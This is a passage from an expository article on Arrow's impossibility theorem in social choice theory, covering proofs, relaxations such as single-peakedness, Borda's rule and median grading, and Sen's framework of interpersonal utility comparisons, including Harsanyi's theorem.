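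The splitting is certain to end only if the society is finite. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) discusses Peter Fishburn's result that an infinite society can satisfy all five conditions. It also discusses Kirman and Sondermann's later analysis, in which every decisive group under such a rule contains a smaller decisive group, so the splitting never ends. Many consider Fishburn's result highly non-constructive because it proves that such a rule exists without showing how to write one down.

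Sen listed these assumptions in a footnote to his Nobel lecture and described the need for three social states as "not perhaps the most unrealistic of assumptions that economists have ever made".

### Finding the cycle directly

The proof by decisive groups establishes that a rule without a dictator must fail somewhere, but it doesn't give an example of the failure. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) gives a procedure for finding one. For any rule without a dictator that meets weak Pareto and independence, it finds a profile at which that rule produces a cycle. D'Antoni assumes that nobody is ever indifferent, in which case society cannot be indifferent either.

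D'Antoni first derives neutrality. Suppose a group M puts both x and z above y, and everyone else puts y above both. Suppose also that everyone puts z above x. If society puts x above y, it must also put z above y, by weak Pareto and transitivity. If everyone instead puts x above z, the same reasoning shows that society must put x above y whenever it puts z above y. By independence, opinions about x and z can't affect how society ranks either of them against y. M therefore gets its way on x over y exactly when it gets its way on z over y.

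For three people, this leaves only eight possible rules. When all three agree, weak Pareto gives the answer. When they disagree, one person is alone against the other two, and by neutrality the answer can't depend on which alternatives they are comparing. We can therefore describe a rule completely by saying whether each person prevails when alone, and three yes-or-no answers can be combined in eight ways.

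| Who prevails when alone against the other two | Number of rules | Description | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1 | Majority voting | Cycle at some profile |
| One person | 3 | That person is a dictator | Always an ordering |
| Two people | 3 | Society reverses the third person's preference unless all agree | Cycle at some profile |
| All three | 1 | The smaller side wins unless all agree | Cycle at some profile |

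Majority voting and the rule that favours the smaller side both produce cycles at Condorcet's profile, in opposite directions. For a rule that reverses person 1's preferences, let person 1 rank zyx, person 2 rank yzx and person 3 rank zxy. Person 1 prefers y to x and person 3 disagrees, so society puts x above y. Person 1 prefers z to y and person 2 disagrees, so society puts y above z. But everyone prefers z to x, so society must put z above x, which completes a cycle. The same argument excludes rules that reverse person 2's or person 3's preferences, leaving only the three dictatorships.

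This table makes the theorem easier to believe than the general proof does, because the reader can see every rule that might have worked. Listing the rules soon becomes impractical, since there are 128 to check for four people and more than two billion for six. D'Antoni's general argument covers them all without a list. In his example of seven people who vote by majority, the procedure produces a profile at which each alternative beats one of the other two by four votes to three and loses to the other by the same margin.

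With two people, the only question left is who prevails when they disagree. Neutrality requires the same answer for every pair of alternatives, so whoever prevails is a dictator. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2026), in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, prove the case of two people and three alternatives geometrically, by counting how many times a closed curve goes round a point. They then show that this case implies the theorem for more alternatives and any larger finite number of people.

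Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend D'Antoni's method to people who may be indifferent. They also prove that any rule which meets all the conditions except transitivity has some profile with a cycle through every alternative. If only three of ten candidates form a cycle, a fourth may still beat everyone and win, but a cycle through all ten leaves no first place, no last place and no ranking in between.

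Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, separates two steps that the older proof combines. He calls a profile dictatorial if society's ranking is the same as some person's and nobody with a different ranking can change it alone. He proves that if every profile is dictatorial in a finite society with at least three alternatives and no ties, society's ranking must match the same person's at all of them. This step needs neither weak Pareto nor independence, which he uses only to prove that every profile is dictatorial.

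## Ways out that still use only rankings and grades

Arrow's theorem needs all five of its conditions, so relaxing any one of them may allow a rule without a dictator. Four kinds of relaxation do not require measuring welfare. A rule may produce ties that are not transitive, handle fewer profiles, use more of the information in each person's ranking, or take grades instead of rankings.

### Vetoes in place of a dictator

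The smallest change is to require transitivity only of strict social preferences, as Plott's path independence allows. Sen showed in 1969 that some rules without a dictator then meet Arrow's other conditions, though he did not expect people to find his own example attractive. Gibbard's theorem about vetoes, from the same year, explains why by showing that every such rule gives power to what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy".

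- An oligarchy is a group whose members get their way when they all agree, and each of whom can block any strict social preference that goes against his own. Notation: G is an oligarchy if, for every profile and all x and y, x Pᵢ y for every i in G implies x P y, and y Pᵢ x for any i in G implies that x P y is false.

Suppose persons 1 and 2 are the oligarchs in a society of three. Person 1 ranks the options xyz and person 2 ranks them zxy. Both prefer x to y, so society puts x above y. They disagree about how z compares with the other two, so society puts z level with both. Person 3's preferences make no difference. If there were only one oligarch, that person would be a dictator.

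Step 1 of the proof by decisive groups, in which power over one pair spreads to every pair, still holds here, and the vetoes follow from it. Let G be a smallest possible decisive group, suppose it has at least two members, and let person i be one of them. Suppose that everyone except i could overrule i on some pair. Then, by step 1, everyone except i would form a decisive group. Let i rank zxy, let the rest of G rank xyz, and let everyone outside G rank yzx. Society puts x above y because all of G does, and y above z because everyone except i does, so it puts x above z. Only the rest of G ranks x above z, so the rest of G is decisive by itself. This contradicts the choice of G as a smallest decisive group, so i must have a veto.

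A small oligarchy ignores most of the population, while the members of a large one rarely all agree on which of two options is better. If ten oligarchs are each equally likely to prefer x or y, independently of one another, they all agree on only one pair in 512 on average. If everybody is an oligarch, the rule can do little more than apply the Pareto comparison.

### Preferences along a line

Unrestricted domain is easier to give up when people's preferences have something in common. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three bears must decide how hot to make their shared porridge. Papa bear likes it as hot as possible, and Mama bear likes it as cold as possible. Baby bear likes it warm, and prefers hot to cold because hot porridge will cool down.

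Two bears prefer warm to hot, two prefer warm to cold, and two prefer hot to cold. The majority ranking is therefore warm, then hot, then cold, with no cycle. The bears disagree about the best temperature, but their preferences share a common structure.

- A profile is single-peaked if we can place the alternatives on one line, the same for everyone, so that each person has a favourite and likes the alternatives on either side of it less the further away they are.

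Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and a single-peaked profile, majority voting always produces an ordering. The top alternative is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite is in the middle when all the voters' favourites are lined up in order. If Baby bear is the median voter and we compare warm porridge with anything hotter, Baby bear and every bear whose favourite is colder form a majority for warm. The same reasoning works for anything colder. Cycles cannot arise among the remaining alternatives either, because a majority cycle over three options requires each of them to be somebody's last choice of the three, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle one last.

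Majority voting then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain, as long as nobody is the median voter in every profile. With an even number of voters, ties can still make the majority preference intransitive. If one voter ranks CAB and another BCA, both rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. In 1980, Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a "phantom" voter whose single-peaked ranking never changes. A phantom who ranks CBA makes the majority ranking CBA. But whoever chooses the phantom's ranking decides in advance which options win ties.

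### Whether discussion helps

Single-peakedness is plausible when people judge the options by a single feature, such as the cost of a project or a candidate's position between left and right. The condition becomes more restrictive as options are added. For a fixed order of the options along a line, four of the six strict rankings of three options are single-peaked, but only 16 of the 120 strict rankings of five options are.

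Some political theorists hope that discussion will bring people closer to a common line. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls. Organisers of these events interview a random sample of the public and send participants balanced briefing papers. Participants spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same questions again. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, an Australian republic, and passenger flights from New Haven's airport.

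For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted. This share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It started at 49 per cent and rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received the least public attention, while on the three best-known issues it started at 75 per cent and hardly changed.

Agreement about the best option fell slightly on average, and rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so the participants had not simply converged on the same answer. List and colleagues suggest that people instead came to agree on what the choice was about. In a discussion of energy, for example, they may learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and natural gas is somewhere between. Each person can then choose a favourite point on that line. Participants may also have copied the rankings of politicians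 they liked. But the share rose by 15 points among those who knew more about the issue at the end, and by only 5 points among those who knew less. This is some evidence that learning mattered, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

These gains are modest. On the seven least-known issues, more than a third of participants still did not fit the best line after the weekend. The 75 per cent on the best-known issues is also less impressive than it looks, because each of those issues had three options, and with three options some line always fits at least two-thirds of people with strict rankings. Cycles become less likely as the share rises, so discussion can make majority voting more reliable, but it does not provide the guaranteed ordering that Arrow wanted. Agreeing on a line can also be a large concession, since somebody who thinks energy policy is mainly about jobs may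 not accept that the question is how to trade cost against cleanliness.

### Dividing a cake

Majority voting does particularly badly when selfish people divide a fixed amount of something. Suppose that three people each care only about the size of their own slice, and consider these divisions, in percentages of the cake:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 60 | 40 | 0 |
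| y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer y to x, persons 1 and 3 prefer z to y, and persons 1 and 2 prefer x to z. A majority also prefers each of these three divisions to an equal one. For any division, a majority prefers some other, because two people can always take the slice of a third who has some cake, share it between themselves, and both be better off.

When people divide a single good and each wants as much of it as possible, only one preference profile is possible, and in this case majority voting produces a cycle at that profile. Restricting the domain therefore helps only if the remaining profiles have the right structure. The preferences here are not single-peaked under any ordering of the three divisions, because each division is somebody's worst.

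In 1969, Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik worked out exactly which restrictions on preferences make majority decisions consistent. These restrictions are weaker than single-peakedness, but Sen says actual preferences would often violate them. He expects majority voting to work well when something like a government's failure to prevent a famine unites the electorate. But welfare economics is largely about distribution, so it often deals with problems like dividing the cake.

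### Counting the options in between

Independence is a more promising condition to relax, because it excludes information that the rankings already contain. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that it is stricter than its best justification requires. That justification is that it prevents spoilers, who lose an election but change its winner by splitting the vote. He gives an example inspired by the Republican primaries of 2016:

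| Share of voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |

If the candidate with the most first-place votes wins, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio from first place to last, Kasich would win instead. Independence rules out this method because the winner would change from Trump to Kasich even though no voter had changed how they rank the two. Maskin proposes a weaker condition that also rules it out.

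- Modified independence: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y and on how many alternatives each person places between them. Notation: if every person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, with the same number of alternatives between them, then f ranks x and y the same way at both.

Rubio's supporters do not place him between Kasich and Trump before or after the change, so the social ranking of Kasich and Trump must stay the same. The Borda count meets this condition because each voter who prefers x to y adds one point to x's lead for every place that separates them, and nothing else about that voter's ranking affects the lead.

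Maskin also argues that the number of options a person ranks between two others is a sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other. Suppose that we know nothing in advance that distinguishes x, y and z, and that a person assigns them three different utilities. If z ranks between x and y, the gap between x and y runs from the highest utility to the lowest, but if z ranks above or below both, the gap covers only two neighbouring utilities. The gap is therefore larger on average when z is in the middle.

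He then proves that, with an unrestricted domain, the Borda count is the only rule that meets modified independence, anonymity and four further requirements.

- Equal treatment of alternatives: if we relabel the alternatives in everyone's ranking, the social ranking changes only by the same relabelling. This is weaker than the neutrality that Arrow's conditions imply.
- Positive responsiveness: if x rises against y in some people's rankings, x does not fall against y in the social ranking, and any tie between them breaks in x's favour.
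- Ranking consistency: if several separate groups would each reach the same strict ranking, the alternative at the top of it also comes first when the groups vote together.
- Continuity: as the shares of voters gradually change, society cannot go from preferring x to preferring y without passing through a tie.

Condorcet's cycle shows where Borda's points come from. Let a third of the voters rank xyz, a third yzx and a third zxy. If society put x above y, relabelling the options would force it to put y above z and z above x, creating a cycle. Putting y above x would also create a cycle, so the two must tie. Two-thirds of the voters put x one place above y, and the other third put y two places above x. One preference of two places therefore balances two preferences of one place, as in the Borda count. None of Maskin's requirements explicitly involves comparing people, but together they determine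 how much one person's preference counts against another's.

The result depends on ranking consistency as well as modified independence. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that meet modified independence, anonymity, equal treatment of candidates, positive responsiveness and the Pareto condition, but are far from Borda counts. Ranking consistency excludes these rules, and Maskin considers it mild because almost every voting method in the literature satisfies it. His proof also treats the voters as a continuum, an idealisation of a very large electorate. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by adding an axiom that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much.

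A more serious objection comes from one of Maskin's own examples. Suppose that 45 per cent of voters rank xzy and 55 per cent rank yxz. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x gets 245 points for every hundred voters, y gets 210 and z gets 145. If the 45 per cent move z to last place, y wins by 255 points to 245. The winner therefore depends on where voters place z, even though nobody ranks it first.

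Maskin sees nothing wrong with this, because z's position between x and y suggests that x's supporters strongly prefer x to y. By his definition, z would be a spoiler only if it changed the result by taking first-place rankings from other candidates. But 55 per cent of voters rank y first in both cases. Supporters of x can also exploit the rule by nominating a similar but slightly less popular candidate. The modified condition is too weak for anyone who wants independence because it stops extra candidates from changing the winner.

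*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes another way to weaken independence, called Coherent IIA. Combined with five axioms that many known voting procedures satisfy, Coherent IIA singles out one method of deciding when one candidate defeats another.

### Fairness without measuring welfare

Marc Fleurbaey would relax independence for reasons of fairness. In his 2007 example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob have apples and oranges, and we are considering whether to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann.

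| Division | Ann | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S, before the transfer | 10 apples, 2 oranges | 3 apples, 11 oranges |
| T, after the transfer | 11 apples, 3 oranges | 2 apples, 10 oranges |

Ann and Bob each want more fruit, so Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S. A division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket. If both consider the two baskets in S equally good, S is envy-free, but T is not, because Bob would rather have Ann's basket. If both consider the two baskets in T equally good, T is envy-free, but S is not, because Ann would rather have Bob's basket.

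Someone who wants to avoid envy would therefore oppose the transfer when S is envy-free and support it when T is. Independence does not allow this, because Ann's and Bob's preferences between S and T are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in how Ann and Bob feel about swapping baskets, and independence excludes that information.

Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, which he credits to Hansson and to Pazner.

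- Weak independence: the social ranking of two options depends only on people's preferences between those two and on which other options each person finds exactly as good as either of them.

Some rules meet weak independence along with Arrow's other four conditions, and they can take envy into account. They do not require comparing Ann's satisfaction with Bob's, since Ann and Bob each judge both baskets by their own tastes. But they require knowing much more about those tastes, including how people feel about divisions that nobody has proposed. They are also of little use in elections. If voters are never indifferent between candidates, no other candidate is exactly as good as x or y, so weak independence is equivalent to Arrow's independence condition and the impossibility returns.

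### Grades instead of rankings

Arrow limited people to rankings to keep out measurements of utility, but this limit also excludes ordinary grades. Suppose each person grades every option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. These grades have an order, but we can't infer from them whether the step from poor to acceptable is as large as the step from good to excellent. They still contain more information than a ranking. Someone who grades A good and B acceptable ranks the two options the same way as someone who grades A good and B terrible, but has a higher opinion of B.

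When an odd number of people grade the options, we can rank the options by their median grades. An option's median grade is the middle one when all its grades are listed from highest to lowest. If we reword Arrow's conditions so that they apply to grades, this rule meets all of them when there are at least three people.

- It works for every combination of grades, and it always produces an ordering because the grades themselves have an order.
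- If everyone gives x a higher grade than y, then x has a higher median grade.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on the grades people give to those two options.
- Nobody is a dictator. If one person grades A good and B poor, and everyone else does the opposite, B comes out above A.

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this approach in 2007 with majority judgment, a method that generalises median grading and uses more of the information in the grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow described voters who sort candidates into classes such as "good" and "very good", and said that this was not included in his theorem and "changes the nature of voting".

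A small example shows how median grading uses the extra information and why it is open to dispute.

| Person | Grade for A | Grade for B | New grade for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | excellent | good | terrible |
| 2 | acceptable | poor | poor |
| 3 | terrible | excellent | excellent |
| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

At first B comes out above A, although two of the three people prefer A. When person 1 lowers B's grade from good to terrible, A comes out above B. Each person still ranks A and B as before, so a rule that used only their rankings of this pair could not have reversed the result.

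The change makes sense if person 1 has learned something bad about B, but he may only have noticed that exaggerating his dislike of B makes A win. Maskin objects to majority judgment partly because such rules reward exaggeration even with only two alternatives, when majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. He adds that no known experiment would verify how strong someone's preference is.

It is also possible that person 1's opinion of B has not changed and he has only started to use "terrible" for anything he would not choose. Balinski and Laraki say that people must share a "common language" of grades, but they do not define this exactly. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if people may have very different thresholds for the same grade, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns. In the example, the rule would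 then have to give the same result before and after person 1's change, since he might only have become a harsher grader.

Grading therefore avoids the impossibility only if one person's "good" means roughly what another's does. This is more plausible for wine judges with shared training than for voters who disagree about what a government is for. Assuming it also means comparing people, though by their standards of judgment rather than by how well off they are.

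### One rule from many axioms

Sen argues that we should expect possibility and impossibility results to be close together in social choice theory. If a set of axioms allows several rules, we can add more axioms until only one rule is left. Adding any requirement that this rule fails then leaves none, so a proof that singles out one rule is always one axiom away from an impossibility theorem.

Maskin's axioms leave only the Borda count. If we drop ranking consistency, Gendler's rules for three candidates become possible again. If we instead keep all of Maskin's axioms and also require that an option most people rank first must win, no rule is left, because the Borda count chooses x in the example where 55 per cent rank y first. Sen concludes that an impossibility theorem does not by itself make social choice hopeless, and that the real issue is whether the axioms are reasonable for the problem.

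## What information about welfare makes possible

Median grading avoids Arrow's impossibility because grades contain information that rankings leave out. Sen built a general framework for studying such information in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. In this framework, a rule uses numbers for how well off each person would be under each alternative, and a separate condition limits which features of those numbers the rule may use.

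### Utility functions in, an ordering out

Sen replaced each person's ordering with a utility function, which assigns a number to every alternative.

- A social welfare functional is a rule that assigns a social ordering to each list of individual utility functions. Notation: F⟨U₁, …, Uₙ⟩ = R, where Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility under x.
- An invariance condition requires utility lists that carry the same usable information to yield the same social ordering. Notation: F⟨U₁, …, Uₙ⟩ = F⟨V₁, …, Vₙ⟩ whenever a permitted change of scale turns the first list into the second.

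Temperature shows why the second definition is needed. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. 20°C looks twice as hot as 10°C, but the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, so the ratio depends on the scale. But the rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C on both scales. An invariance condition applies the same test to utility. The social ordering must not depend on any feature of the numbers that a permitted change of scale would alter.

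Arrow's other conditions carry over with little change. Independence now requires the social ranking of x and y to stay the same whenever everybody's utilities under x and y do. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that Arrow's version is equivalent to this one combined with a ban on using any information except individual orderings. Sen's framework separates the two, so we can lift the ban and keep independence.

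A further condition, Pareto indifference, requires society to rank two alternatives equally if each person is equally well off under both. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, explain that with an unrestricted domain, this condition and independence together make the social ranking depend only on people's utilities. We can then compare alternatives as lists of utilities, writing (9, 1) for any alternative that gives person 1 a utility of 9 and person 2 a utility of 1.

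The table gives the main cases. Every rule in it also satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and the rules in the last three rows treat everybody alike. The table does not cover how the rules break ties.

| Usable information | Permitted changes of scale | Rules that survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's order, no comparison between people | Any increasing function, a different one for each person | Dictatorships |
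| Each person's gaps, no comparison between people | aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, with a separate positive aᵢ and a separate bᵢ for each person | Dictatorships |
| Comparable levels | Any increasing function, the same for everybody | Rules that follow one position, such as the worst off |
| Comparable gains | aUᵢ + bᵢ, with the same positive a for everybody and a separate bᵢ for each person | The sum of utilities |
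| Comparable levels and gains | aUᵢ + b, with the same positive a and the same b for everybody | The sum, the rules that follow one position, and some mixtures |

### Why cardinal utility alone does not help

The second row is the surprising one, because cardinal utility measures how strongly each person prefers one option to another, which seemed to be the information missing from the voting cycle. Sen proved in 1970, as Theorem 8*2 of his book, that Arrow's impossibility remains even with this information if we still can't compare one person's utility with another's.

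Suppose Ann has a utility of 10 under x and 0 under y, while Bob has 0 under x and 1 under y. The totals are 10 for x and 1 for y, so adding utilities ranks x above y. But without comparisons of utility between people, the size of Bob's unit is arbitrary. If we multiply his scale by 20, he has 0 under x and 20 under y, and y now has the higher total, 20 to 10. Nothing about Ann or Bob has changed, so the sum rule fails the invariance condition.

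The same problem affects every rule except a dictatorship. Independence means that the ranking of x and y can depend only on each person's numbers for those two options. If a person's numbers are p and q, we can turn them into any other pair p* and q* in the same order by multiplying by a = (p* − q*) / (p − q) and adding b = p* − ap. To turn Ann's 10 and 0 into 3 and 2, for example, we multiply by 0.1 and add 2. Invariance requires the ranking of x and y to stay the same after each such change, so it can depend only on which option each person prefers. The rule therefore uses only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies. Sen wrote that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", a line that Baccelli quotes.

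Cardinal utilities show how strongly a person prefers one option to another only by comparison with a third option. For example, "Ann's gap between x and y is twice her gap between y and z" remains true however we rescale her utilities. But independence forbids using z to rank x and y, so the ranking can't use this information.

A rule called relative utilitarianism drops independence and uses this information. It rescales each person's utilities so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0, then adds them up. Suppose a third option z gives Ann 5 and Bob 4. After rescaling, Ann has 1 under x and 0 under y, and Bob has 0 under x and 0.25 under y, so x ranks above y, 1 to 0.25. Multiplying Bob's original utilities by 20 no longer changes the result. But if z instead gives Ann 40 and Bob 0.5, Ann has 0.25 under x and Bob has 1 under y, so y ranks above x.

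Many social choice theorists take such rules as proof that social choice doesn't require comparing people. Baccelli accepts that nobody has to assume in advance that utilities are comparable, but he argues that the rule still involves comparing people. It measures each person's gain as a share of the range between their worst and best options, then weighs these shares against each other. The rule's weakness is that everyone's full range counts equally. If the options include Ann's death but differ only trivially for Bob, giving Bob his favourite option instead of his least favourite counts for as much as saving Ann's life.

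Baccelli also describes an exception that keeps independence. Suppose that each person's utility is positive and has a meaningful zero, as weight does but Celsius temperature does not, so that we may multiply a person's scale but not add to it. We can then rank options by the product of people's utilities. If Ann has 10 under x and 2 under y, and Bob has 1 and 4, the products are 10 and 8, so x wins. Multiplying Bob's scale by 20 changes the products to 200 and 160, and x still wins. The proof of Theorem 8*2 doesn't apply here because it requires both multiplying by a and adding b to turn one pair of numbers into another. However, it is difficult to find a meaningful zero for welfare.

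### One choice under two rules

The two best-known rules that use comparisons often disagree. Suppose that x gives two people (9, 1) and y gives them (4, 4).

- The sum rule adds up utilities. The totals are 10 and 8, so it puts x above y.
- The worst-off rule, also called maximin, looks only at whoever has the lowest utility. These utilities are 1 and 4, so it puts y above x.

The rules also need different information. If only levels are comparable, we may replace every utility with its square root, because this keeps the levels in the same order. Option x becomes (3, 1) and option y becomes (2, 2). The worst-off rule still puts y above x, by 2 to 1, but the sums are now equal at 4.

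If only gains are comparable, we may add 10 to person 2's utilities, which makes the options x = (9, 11) and y = (4, 14). The sum rule still ranks x above y, by 20 to 18. But the lowest utility is now 9 under x and 4 under y, so the worst-off rule favours x instead of y. Comparing gains alone can't identify who is worst off, so that rule needs comparable levels. The sum rule needs comparable gains, because levels alone can't show whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

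### Comparable levels: a position decides

Arrow's impossibility disappears once we can compare utility levels between people, but few rules become available. If we treat everybody alike and set ties aside, every remaining rule ranks options by the utility of whoever holds some fixed position, such as the worst off, the second worst off or the best off. Blackorby and Bossert call these rules positional dictatorships.

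We can see why with two people by comparing (9, 1) first with (5, 3) and then with (4, 2). In both comparisons, (9, 1) has the best-off person and the worst-off person. A single increasing function turns the first comparison into the second by taking 5 to 4 and 3 to 2 and leaving 9 and 1 unchanged, so the verdict must be the same in both.

The verdict can't be a tie. If (9, 1) tied with both (5, 3) and (4, 2), then (5, 3) would also tie with (4, 2), although both people are better off under (5, 3). The rule must therefore always favour the more spread-out option or always favour the narrower one. In the first case it favours whichever option is better for the best-off person, and in the second, whichever is better for the worst-off person. With more people there are more positions in the welfare ranking, and the rule may follow the median instead.

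The worst-off rule judges each option by the utility of whoever is worst off under it, so nobody has power by virtue of being a particular person, as a dictator does. If x gives Ann 9 and Bob 1, and v gives Ann 2 and Bob 8, the rule compares Bob's 1 with Ann's 2 and chooses v, which Bob prefers. If Ann and Bob swapped utilities, the rule would still choose v, but Ann would then be the one who prefers it.

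But a rule of this kind still uses only one person's utility from each option. The worst-off rule chooses an option that gives everybody 2 over one that gives one person 1 and a million others 100. If we can compare only levels of utility, we can't say that the million lose a great deal while the one person gains little. The rule also ranks (9, 1) and (4, 1) equally, although person 1 is better off under the first and person 2 is no worse off.

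The leximin rule corrects the last fault by comparing the next worst off when the worst off are tied. It ranks (9, 1) above (4, 1), but if person 2's utility in the first option falls from 1 to 0.999, it ranks (4, 1) higher. Blackorby and Bossert exclude leximin in their result about positions by requiring continuity, which prevents small changes in utility from causing large changes in the social ranking.

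### Comparable gains and the sum

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if gains in welfare can be compared between people but levels can't, the only rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions rank options by a weighted sum of utilities. Requiring the rule to treat everyone alike makes the weights equal.

The example of (9, 1) and (4, 4) shows how this works for two people. Because we treat them alike, (4, 0) and (0, 4) rank equally. We may add a different constant to each person's scale, and adding 5 to person 1's and 1 to person 2's shows that (9, 1) and (5, 5) also rank equally. Both people are better off under (5, 5) than under (4, 4), so society must rank (9, 1) above (4, 4). The same steps work for any two options with different totals. The other conditions therefore imply that a gain to one person can make up for an equal loss to another, so we don't have to assume it.

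The sum of utilities does not depend on how utility is distributed among people. Sen objects that if someone gets less utility than others from any given income because of a disability, maximising the sum gives that person a smaller share of the total income. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off would give them a larger share.

Knowing how people's gains and losses rank by size doesn't tell us which option has the higher total utility. Suppose that moving from y to x benefits person 1 and harms persons 2 and 3, and that we know only that person 1's gain is larger than person 2's loss, which is larger than person 3's. If the changes are +5, −4 and −3, the total falls by 2. If they are +5, −2 and −1, it rises by 2. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, proves that a rule for comparing x and y that may use only the ranking of gains between them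 must add up the utilities of two people with equal weight and ignore everybody else.

The usual framework avoids this by starting with numbers, but we can construct such numbers only by looking at other options. Suppose that person 2 has 0 under x, 4 under y and 7 under z. Person 2's gain of 3 from y to z equals person 3's loss in the first case. The combined losses of persons 2 and 3 therefore equal the gap of 7 between x and z on person 2's scale, which is larger than person 1's gain of 5. The sum rule satisfies independence once we have the numbers, but as Roberts points out, we used "irrelevant" alternatives to get them.

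### Levels and gains together

When both levels and gains are comparable, we can combine the two approaches. For two people, one such rule adds their utilities but counts the worse-off person's utility twice. It gives (9, 1) a score of 11 and (4, 4) a score of 12, so it prefers (4, 4), as the worst-off rule does. But it prefers (12, 1) to (4, 4), because a large enough gain to the better-off person outweighs the loss to the other.

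Many people dislike one feature of mixtures of this kind, which appears with three people. Suppose that we count the utility of the worst-off person three times, the middle person twice and the best-off person once, and that our choice doesn't affect C's utility.

| C's utility | Score if A and B get (8, 8) | Score if A and B get (4, 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24 | 23 |
| 20 | 60 | 62 |

C's welfare decides what we should do about A and B, even though C has nothing at stake. Blackorby and Bossert describe a condition that rules out this influence. Suppose we add that condition, require society to prefer any change that helps somebody and harms nobody, and rule out an extreme bias towards the better off. If there are at least three people and they all count alike, the only rules left are leximin and the sum of welfare, apart from how ties between equal sums are broken. If we also require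 continuity, only the sum is left.

Someone who cares about inequality has good reason to reject the condition about C, because whether A is among the worst off depends on how well everyone else is doing.

### Partial comparability

We may be able to compare people's welfare roughly even if we can't compare it exactly. Sen's example is the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total loss of the other Romans who suffered. We can accept this without knowing how to convert Nero's utility into anyone else's.

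Sen made the idea exact by allowing a range of conversions between people's units of welfare. Suppose we estimate that Nero gains 100 units and each of 1,000 Romans loses 5, but our estimate of the size of Nero's unit relative to each Roman's could be wrong by a factor of up to 10 in either direction. Nero's gain is then worth between 10 and 1,000 of the Romans' units. The Romans lose 5,000 in total, so the fire lowers the sum of welfare under every permitted conversion. If only 100 Romans suffered, their total loss would be 500, which falls inside the range, so Sen's rule would leave the two options unranked.

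The narrower the range of conversions we allow between people's units of welfare, the more comparability we are assuming. If we allow only one conversion, the sum rule gives a complete ranking. If we allow any conversion, we can rank two options only when nobody's interests conflict, as in the Pareto comparison. Anything between these extremes gives an incomplete ranking, and Arrow required a complete one. This matters little to a planner who only has to avoid bad decisions, and Sen argues that limited comparability is often enough to reach a decision.

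Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the conversions and ranking options by their expected total, which makes the ranking complete again. A more cautious planner might rank one option above another only if its total is very probably higher. Both approaches require judging how likely each conversion is to be right, and those probabilities may be as hard to defend as the choice of a single conversion.

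### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a different argument for adding up utilities, based on how people choose between risky prospects. If Ann finds a guaranteed holiday in Wales just as good as an even chance of Italy or staying at home, we can give Wales a utility halfway between those of Italy and home. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's preferences over such gambles meet certain consistency conditions, we can assign utilities this way and the person will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility.

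Greaves and Lederman (2016) summarise Harsanyi's theorem in *Aggregating extended preferences*. If the preferences of each individual and of society over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences between gambles, then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents society's preferences.

This does not contradict Arrow, because the theorem concerns one profile at a time and does not restrict how the weights change from one profile to another. It also does not determine what the weights should be. To choose them, we have to decide how much one person's utility counts against another's, a comparison Robbins thought science could not make.

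Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem does not support utilitarianism, because utilities derived from gambles may not measure welfare. Perhaps Wales would give Ann half the extra welfare that Italy would, or perhaps it would give her much less and she simply dislikes gambling. John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

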